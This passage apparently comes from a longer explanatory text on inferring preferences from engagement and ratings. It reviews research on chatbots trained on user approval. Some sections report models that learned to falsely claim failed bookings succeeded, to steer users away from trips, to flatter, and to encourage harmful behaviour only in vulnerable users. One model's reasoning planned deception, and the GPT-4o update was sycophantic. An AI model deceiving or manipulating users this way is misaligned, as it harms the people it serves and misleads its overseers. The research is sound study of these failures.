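The last three rows all average four messages, but the conversations are worth 0, 2 and 4 to her. A developer who looked at the length of every session could tell the bottom row from the two above it, because a quarter of its sessions end after one message, compared with a sixth in the other two. But no number of recorded sessions would let the developer tell those two rows apart. Their values of p and q are swapped, which leaves the whole spread of session lengths unchanged. Each session's length is the sum of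 its wanted and unwanted parts, and the log does not show where one ends and the other begins.

Engagement can diverge from value even without compulsion. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best content, it must either be harder to put down or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If a chatbot spreads an answer over several messages so that each is worth only 1.2 and q rises to 0.8, with p still at 0, the average session has five messages and a utility of 1. Nora's session is then more than twice as long as in the top row of the table and half as valuable, although she has no trouble stopping.

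Developers can use other data to estimate how much use is unwanted. If they ask Nora how many messages she wanted and she says two when she had four, the unwanted part is 2, which makes p equal to 2/3. They can also insert a break, so that people can reflect on whether to continue. People who still want more will mostly carry on, so a large number of departures suggests that impulse was keeping people there. Developers can also count how many people open the app, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that people are using it more than they want to. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

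Each of these methods relies on an assumption about people's behaviour, for example that a break interrupts impulsive use rather than just annoying everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against aiming to minimise regretted use, since people who never open the app have no regretted use but also get no benefit from it.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), which the same three researchers later wrote with Jens Ludwig, names the general difficulty. It distinguishes predicting what people will do from inferring what they wanted from what they did. Its example is an imagined smart pantry that learns a household's tastes from what its members eat. The pantry reliably restocks the milk, but one member cannot leave a bag of Doritos unfinished and has dealt with this by buying only small bags. The pantry detects how quickly the Doritos disappear and orders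 bigger bags. Although it predicts eating very well, its owner would gladly be rid of it.

Behavioural data have been compared to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long an echo takes to return, but to calculate the distance they need to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. They can't learn this by collecting more echoes. Similarly, collecting more clicks improves a forecast of the next click but doesn't show how clicking relates to what users want.

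An audit of Facebook that they describe gives some idea of how to proceed. The site's main feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower than users' own stated interest in those posts would justify. The tool that suggests new friends did not show this pattern. Users seem to scroll through a feed quickly and automatically, whereas they choose friends more deliberately, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure appeared to increase the bias. Developers can look for places where people's quick and slow behaviour diverge, and be more careful about inferring preferences there. (Experiments that rank content by what users say they want, and not by engagement, belong with reflective judgment.)

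The necessary data often don't exist. Contractors who compare chatbot answers get tired, and so do radiologists. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet developers who train software on their diagnoses typically don't record how long each radiologist had been working.

Partial corrections can still be worthwhile. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, and search engineers used this finding to improve rankings without knowing all the other reasons people click. More ambitiously, *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to infer people's motives from records of their computer use. Raters found these inferences deeper than those of an earlier method, though slightly less accurate on average (1.30 against 1.72, on a scale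 from −3 to 3). In a trial with 12 people, an assistant that used the inferred motives did better at addressing their underlying needs. This result is encouraging, but the trial was small, and as Taylor would point out, people can recognise themselves in a wrong explanation of their motives.

### Measuring unwanted use

Researchers have to give people a way to avoid unwanted use to find out how much of it there is. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit, where using something now makes a person want it more later, and poor self-control, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

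To measure habit, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use was partly habitual, because people responding only to the money should have returned to their earlier level of use as soon as the payments ended.

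To measure self-control, another random group could set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override them immediately. Nobody was paid to use the limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end of the study. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Like Nora's deletion of the app, setting a limit is a choice that a session log would miss, and it conflicts with the choices the log contains.

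Combining the two results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is close to the second row of the table, where one message in three is unwanted, though the two models define excess use differently. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that the excess varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%. A developer who discounted everyone's engagement by 31% would discount the first group's use too much and the second group's far too little.

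The 31% estimate calls for some caution. The experiment took place in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos became so common. The participants were volunteers and not typical of American adults, although adjusting for their demographics made the estimate larger. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The 48-minute figure depends on the economic model, whereas the 22-minute figure comes from directly comparing the two groups.

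Participants without limits repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 4% on average, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. This complicates the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people correctly foresee how long they will stay. Someone who underestimates this may keep opening an app after its value to her has fallen below zero. The sudden quitting that the model predicts as a warning would then come late or not at all.

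### Using a product because everyone else does

People can also use a product they wish did not exist, even without any failure of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students. They asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They said that a real offer might follow, at a randomly chosen price, if a student's answers implied that she would accept it, so a student who exaggerated could miss out on a deal she wanted.

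*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), written for policymakers, describes an experiment in which the average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the platform while everyone else stayed, and the average Instagram user wanted $47. By the usual standards of economics, these are valuable products. But when the researchers asked about a deactivation covering all participating students on campus, including the users themselves, the average user would have paid $24 to be without TikTok and $6 to be without Instagram.

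| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leaving when others are also asked to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among users who wished the platform didn't exist but kept using it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said their main reason was fear of missing out. When asked about a maps app for comparison, only 5% of students said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

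On the payment question, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some of the gap may exist because users see a month's break with everyone they know as different from abolishing TikTok. College students also care a great deal about what other students are doing, so the amounts may be smaller for older people.

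Separating impulsive choices from reflective ones would not have uncovered this. A student can think carefully, decide to spend half an hour on Instagram because all her friends are there, stop as planned and regret none of it. Her choice is good evidence that she prefers using Instagram to being the only one who doesn't, but it doesn't show whether she prefers a campus with Instagram to one without it, because no individual user gets to choose between them.

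### Engagement as a training signal for chatbots

Developers have trained chatbots directly on this kind of evidence. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers did this on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. To avoid paying contractors to rank replies, they labeled replies using the conversations themselves. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it and unengaging if the user left. They trained a reward model on these labels. The chatbot then drafted several replies each time, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

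Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the number of users who stayed with the app rose by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues say they were trying to build an entertaining product, and their assumption that people talk longer to a chatbot they enjoy is reasonable for that purpose. But the labels can't distinguish between rows of the table with the same session length. Suppose Nora mentions that it is late, and the chatbot reminds her that she wanted to be asleep by eleven and wishes her good night. If she goes to bed, the reply that helped her most that evening is labeled a failure.

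In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, return visits are better evidence than session length because the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app. The two measures can conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, who had the longest conversations returned for fewer conversations, though this is only a correlation. But people don't always return after careful thought. Over 70% of participants in the screen-time experiment said they often or always checked their phones immediately on waking, and fear of missing out also brings people back.

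A study from Meta used a signal that looks more like an opinion, the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can add to a message by holding a finger on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that paid experts working from guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities, which is a fair criticism of standard RLHF. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive hearts and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

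Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers labelled every message without one as a negative example, which grouped satisfied users who didn't bother to react with annoyed ones. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether users were still active in their second week, so engagement still helped determine which opinions counted.

In a live test, giving the heart score a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling the weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they achieved the increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The heart model also lowered the scores of some appropriate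 refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

When they pushed the heart score too hard, the chatbot began ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers had noticed that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly. Farewells therefore earned a high score at Meta, while Chai's simplest labels marked down whatever came just before a user left. Neither result shows whether people want a chatbot to say goodbye. (Whether a system trained on such signals learns to manipulate the people who give them is the subject of the next section.)

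### When engagement is good evidence

Much engagement reflects value. People go back to a good dictionary because it is useful. A product can be valuable even when people heavily overuse it. Allcott and colleagues put the annual loss from self-control problems with social media in the United States at about $20 billion, and cite estimates that single platforms give their users between $50 billion and over $300 billion in value a year. The larger estimates depend on the assumption that everyone else is on the platform, which Bursztyn and colleagues question. But they are still a good reason not to treat every long session as a sign of poor self-control.

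Content that is hard to put down may also be better. Suppose that Nora's messages become more valuable as they become more compelling, so that v is 2 + p, with q at 0.5 and W at 1 as before. As p increases, her utility rises from 2 to a peak of about 2.17 when p is 0.29, then falls to zero when p is about 0.78. A developer who refused to make the messages any more compelling would have deprived her of that small improvement. But if the developer had kept increasing p to lengthen her sessions, her utility would have fallen to zero by the time they grew from 2 messages to about 5.6.

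Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility if none of the content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose p, which reflects how hard an item is to put down, is never above 0.05, every item's average value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best available content produces sessions of four items with a utility of about 4. Their formula shows that maximising engagement alone would then lower the user's utility by at most about 0.5. If p can go as high as 0.5, the possible loss rises to about 2.45, and the guarantee is weak.

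A developer comparing two versions of a translation tool may well meet both conditions. A general chatbot is unlikely to meet the second, because people may use one conversation to understand a diagnosis and another to fill ten minutes at a bus stop. The first condition is doubtful for a companion app like Nora's. Developers can check it by offering a random group of users a daily limit that is awkward to override, and seeing how many set one and how much their use falls. Allcott and colleagues suggest judging individual features in a similar way, by asking whether people would want them if they chose in advance. If Nora, at six in the evening, would switch off the messages that keep her talking at midnight, the extra minutes are poor evidence that she values those messages.

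## Choices influenced by the system that learns from them

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the chatbot can keep Nora talking longer than she wants, but it cannot change what she wants. A system that talks to her every night might also change what she wants, as when six weeks of flattery turned her into a willing user. A chatbot trained on her star ratings can earn more stars by giving her better conversations or by getting her to rate the same conversations more highly. Training rewards both because the developer records only the stars.

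The higher ratings then go into the next round of training, which makes the system more likely to do whatever raised them. Its influence therefore gets stronger each time it works, unlike that of a phobia or a countdown clock, which isn't trained on the choices it distorts.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means influencing a person's choice by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and three co-authors found that more precise definitions depend on four disputed conditions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight to New York. The booking tool returns an error she cannot see, and the assistant asks whether she really wants to go in such bad weather.

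An assistant has an incentive to change a user's mind if doing so earns it a better rating than admitting an error. A developer can often identify this incentive from the training setup without reading any conversations. But the incentive alone does not amount to manipulation, since a travel agent on commission also has an incentive to sway customers and may never act on it.

Intent is harder to establish. A friend who mentions the weather because she is worried about a storm is not manipulating anyone, and researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Carroll and his co-authors avoid the question by calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. A developer can test for that by checking whether the assistant mentions the weather more often when the booking tool has failed.

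In this case, the developer can also check whether the influence was hidden by comparing the tool's error message with what the assistant told the traveller. Some philosophers think manipulation is essentially hidden influence, but others point to guilt trips, which can be manipulative even when the target recognizes them. If Nora's chatbot tells her how lonely it will be when she leaves, she may know the message is meant to keep her there and stay anyway.

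Harm is the hardest condition for developers to observe. The traveller may never find out whether the trip would have been worth it, and the conversation ends long before anyone could know. Many people would also say that manipulation can be harmless, as when someone uses an invented statistic to frighten a friend into seeing a doctor.

Attempts at manipulation can also fail. In experiments on public policy, finance and health, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The change in beliefs and behaviour matters more for preference learning, because a tactic that changes nobody's mind leaves the ratings unchanged. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, classify manipulative output by whether it affects what users believe,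 how long they stay or what they decide. Output that changes users' beliefs can also change the standard they use to rate the system.

### A model in which preferences change

Ordinary training assumes that one fixed function scores everything the system does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead model the score as depending on the person's state of mind, which includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. Each action by the AI can change that state, so the person may score the same action differently before and after the change.

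Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. From then on he scores each one at +100. Showing him nothing scores 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for n steps, the total is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if doing so would raise the average score per step.

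Bob's later scores are sincere, so a developer who looked for careless or dishonest ratings would find nothing wrong with them. The obvious remedy, going by his original preferences, protects Bob if the developer measured them before the conversion. If the developer measured them afterwards, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will try to steer him back to them if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

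A system that acts on someone's initial preferences can even have an incentive to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. A system that acts on this initial preference will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his younger self would have approved.

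Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step |
| The person's at the start | Lock-in, or a lifetime of poetry for Derek |
| The person's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help anyone improve on that, and may still push Derek into poetry |
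| The person's at each moment, provided that the AI does not alter how their preferences develop | The AI may be able to do very little |
| The person's immediate reaction only | Clickbait does well, and the AI cannot plan |
| That of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still lead the person away from that version |
| Every version's, with each at least as satisfied as if the AI had done nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies, as with Bob |

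Each objective either permits influence that people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the objective in the second row, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Recommender systems that add up clicks over time resemble the objective in the first row.

Changing how far ahead the system plans has mixed effects. A system that considers only the next click has no incentive to change someone's opinions gradually, but it will choose clickbait. A system with a longer horizon can account for users losing trust in clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to accept Bob's initial −100.

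These constructed examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also rely on the assumption that the developer knows everyone's preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues point out that this makes the conclusion more worrying, since even perfect knowledge would not settle which version of Bob to please. A more serious limitation is that Bob can't directly express a preference about being influenced, which is what Frankfurt would want to ask him about.

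### Training on the approval of simulated users

It was still possible that real training methods would never produce such strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

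They did this in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drinking or violence, and rated it highly when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to do it. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, and users gave low ratings if the model told them about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to cast doubt on the trip.

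In the third setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as take up smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which improved their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the first model.

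The researchers had designed these users to reward bad answers, so it is not very surprising that the model gave such answers. A second experiment, in the therapy setting, is harder to dismiss. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users exploitable, and the other 98% preferred sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user, as a chatbot with a memory might. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and to behave properly with everyone else, even when the profiles did not say that those users were gullible.

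Training on approval rewards a model for treating users differently. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of being encouraged to have another drink. Giving everyone sound advice pleases 98 users, but a model that can tell the groups apart can please all 100. The developer sees approval rise by two percentage points, while two people who used to get sound advice are now encouraged to drink. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this change when 2% of users were exploitable, because the trained model scored no differently from the original.

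Paid raters are somewhat better protected, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But such tricks do exist. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which RLHF made a model better at convincing human evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

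Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They gave the judge a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which the judge could easily detect, but it talked users out of booking more often. Travellers would eventually find out that they had no ticket, but they might never realise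 that the model had influenced their decision to stay at home.

Filtering failed in another way in the therapy and political settings. There, the judge could recognise much of the finished model's output as harmful, so the developer could at least have detected the problem. But the model had learned that behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had let through. Removing the worst examples did not stop it from generalising from the milder ones. (How developers might detect that an influence has overridden a preference is a question for the later discussion of excluding, reweighting and modelling choices.)

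Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and sometimes included plans to deceive the user. They are rightly cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

The experiments used small models and no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with risky decisions was unrealistic. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so they did not test the slow conversion that the Bob example describes. Their results show that if a small group of people reward bad answers and the model can identify them, a simple training method can teach the model to exploit them.

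### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem affected the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings had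 probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

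The company had therefore used the same kind of evidence to train the model and to check the result. If ratings are biased towards flattery, a trial that counts ratings will be too, however many people take part. The testers' unease was valuable as separate evidence because they were judging how the model ought to behave, not just whether they had enjoyed a conversation.

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people get tired of, just as longer horizons help with clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues' model suggests that it would not help with flattery that people come to believe, because a user who has accepted that he is exceptionally talented but unappreciated may still be very satisfied a year later.

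### How people rate an AI that agrees with them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

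In one experiment in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants in both groups called the AI objective or unbiased about equally often, so the flattery does not seem to have been obvious to them.

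One weakness is that the comparison version was instructed to treat the person's actions as morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may be a reaction to harsh criticism. The other experiment deals with this better. Its 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Each then read an AI answer that either agreed with those readers or sided with the participant. They too rated the flattering answers 9% higher. In both experiments each participant saw only one kind of answer, so nobody knowingly chose flattery over frankness. A 9% difference is modest, but training can magnify a small difference, as in the business-plan case.

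In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude might, for example, confirm that strangers were persecuting the user or script the user's messages to a partner. Severe potential for any one kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

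Ratings were different when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Conversations in which the AI had distorted someone's actions got far fewer thumbs up than average. Some of these users had sent a message that the AI wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief got more thumbs up than average, and most of those users went on believing it. Bob's example predicts this pattern. Developers can use ratings to detect influence that people come to regret, but when the influence has changed what people believe, they approve of it.

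The study cannot show that distortion caused the high ratings. Sharma and colleagues did not know how the same people would have rated a different answer, the classifier made mistakes, and most users never rate anything. They also found some reassuring evidence when they had one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite problematic answers. Its choices contained about as many problematic answers as an unselected sample did, so it neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse. OpenAI's account similarly suggests that a bias in raw ratings does less damage when other signals counteract it.

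### Influence that people welcome

A developer might object that all advice influences people. A doctor who persuades a patient to take prescribed tablets has changed what the patient wants, and the patient may be grateful. If influence made approval worthless, nobody could learn from a good doctor's reviews. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They also observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. A girl who hates her first piano lesson and loves every one after it could have exactly the same scores as Bob.

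Suppose, in the reverse of Bob's conversion, that an AI is instructed to talk a man out of a conspiracy theory he already believes. The AI gives him accurate evidence, he checks it, and he drops the theory. This would be hard to call manipulation, even though the AI was trying to change what he believed.

But persuasion can work without being accurate. If the man had not checked the evidence, invented statistics might have changed his mind just as well, and he might have been just as grateful. A developer who rewards a system for changing minds therefore has to check separately whether its claims are true, which, unlike intent, is something people can check.

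Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. On their account, whether an AI disempowers someone depends on whether her beliefs are accurate and whether her judgments and actions reflect her own values. An AI does not disempower her merely by changing her behaviour or because she defers to it. For example, people who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars without being worse off.

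The condition that a person's actions reflect her values is difficult to apply if the system has had months to change those values. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that has learned a lot about a user could gradually move her preferences in a commercially or politically useful direction, and calls this "preference laundering". After enough of this, her actions would still reflect her values, but they would be values the system had changed. Goodin used the word "laundering" for nearly the opposite, the removal of objectionable preferences.

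The objection is right that influence can be good for people, but their approval afterwards does not prove that it was. The piano pupil's five stars at the end of the year are weak evidence by themselves, since Bob would give five stars too. Her case looks better because of facts that the lessons did not produce, for instance that she asked for the lessons knowing they might change her tastes, or that she was free to stop.

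A developer can also explain the influence to the person and see whether she still approves. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like sycophantic AI less once they can see what it is doing, though they did not test this. The traveller who stayed at home would probably take back her thumbs up if she learned that the booking had failed and that the assistant had brought up the weather to avoid saying so. The pianist would probably not mind learning that her teacher had chosen easy, cheerful pieces to get her through the first month.

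## Answers with no settled preference behind them

Some people who rate AI output have no preference about it. Suppose a user types "Hello", a chatbot replies "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and a contractor has to score the reply from 1 to 100. She may have no view on whether it deserves 60 or 80, but she can't move on without entering a number.

Survey researchers call an answer with no settled preference behind it a non-attitude. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, many of their answers changed almost at random. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

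The psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995 how people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference shows something about what a person cares about, but a different wording of the question might have brought other considerations to mind and produced a different answer.

### Four kinds of rating

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort ratings into four categories. The examples below come from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's scores for chatbots' replies. Each row gives one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions.

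| Category | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The greeting above | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
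| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training |

The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Since they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. All 18 small-talk cases came out as non-attitudes, which the researchers cite as support for their categories. But that result was almost automatic, because they sorted cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange. Even the greeting is not quite conclusive, because PRISM showed people several replies side by side, and someone who had just read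 three warmer greetings might reasonably have scored a flat one at 10.

Their wider estimates of inconsistency are less reliable. In PRISM, they count 136 of 683 pairs of similar items as inconsistent, but only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed, so a person could score them differently without contradicting herself.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues count 240 of 673 similar pairs in this dataset as inconsistent. In 106 of those 240, the rater gave the more harmful request the higher score, which the appendix treats as correct.

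The best evidence from PluriHarms comes from three pairs of requests that differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels, although both involved disabling safety systems. The average scores for these two requests were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction. Few laypeople know what boron does in a reactor, and some participants were probably guessing from how alarming the request sounded.

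### Does removing inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. To identify these raters, they grouped the requests by theme, such as crime or privacy, and calculated for each person

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

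People below the median on this measure rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than people above it. Because the more inconsistent people were also more lenient, the researchers conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise.

The formula accounts for the possibility that strict raters look consistent only because their ratings are near the end of the scale. Someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 has little room to vary, but her ratings also vary little overall, so the denominator is small too.

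A ceiling that affects only the serious requests is harder to dismiss as a reason why strict raters look consistent. Suppose Sam rates five requests about crime at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder requests at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Ruth judges them as he does but adds 40 points to each rating, up to the maximum of 100, so her ratings for crime are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. Her inconsistency on crime is 0.06 and Sam's is about 0.38, which makes her look far more reliable. But if the milder requests also form a theme, Ruth's inconsistency there is 0.74, and her average over the two themes is slightly worse than Sam's. The ceiling therefore makes strict raters look consistent only if serious themes dominate the average. This could happen, because mild requests may not fit any theme of harm, and the appendices report no test for it.

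More fundamentally, the formula never compares two ratings of the same request. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. A careful rater might give 5 to a question about protecting her own medical records and 95 to a request for help stealing someone else's. Her privacy ratings vary widely because she noticed the difference, but the formula makes her look less consistent than someone who gives both requests 90 because they mention medical records. This could also explain why the "inconsistent" raters seemed lenient, since anyone who gives mild requests low scores will have a lower average.

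The 18.6% figure appears to be a mistake. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published figure is close to 28 out of 150, so someone may have added the two results together. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the average by only about half as much. The researchers do not report the effect of removing a random half, which would also change some close verdicts. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

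### Rethinking or fatigue

Asking people exactly the same question again avoids most of these problems. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The researchers analysed the choices of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

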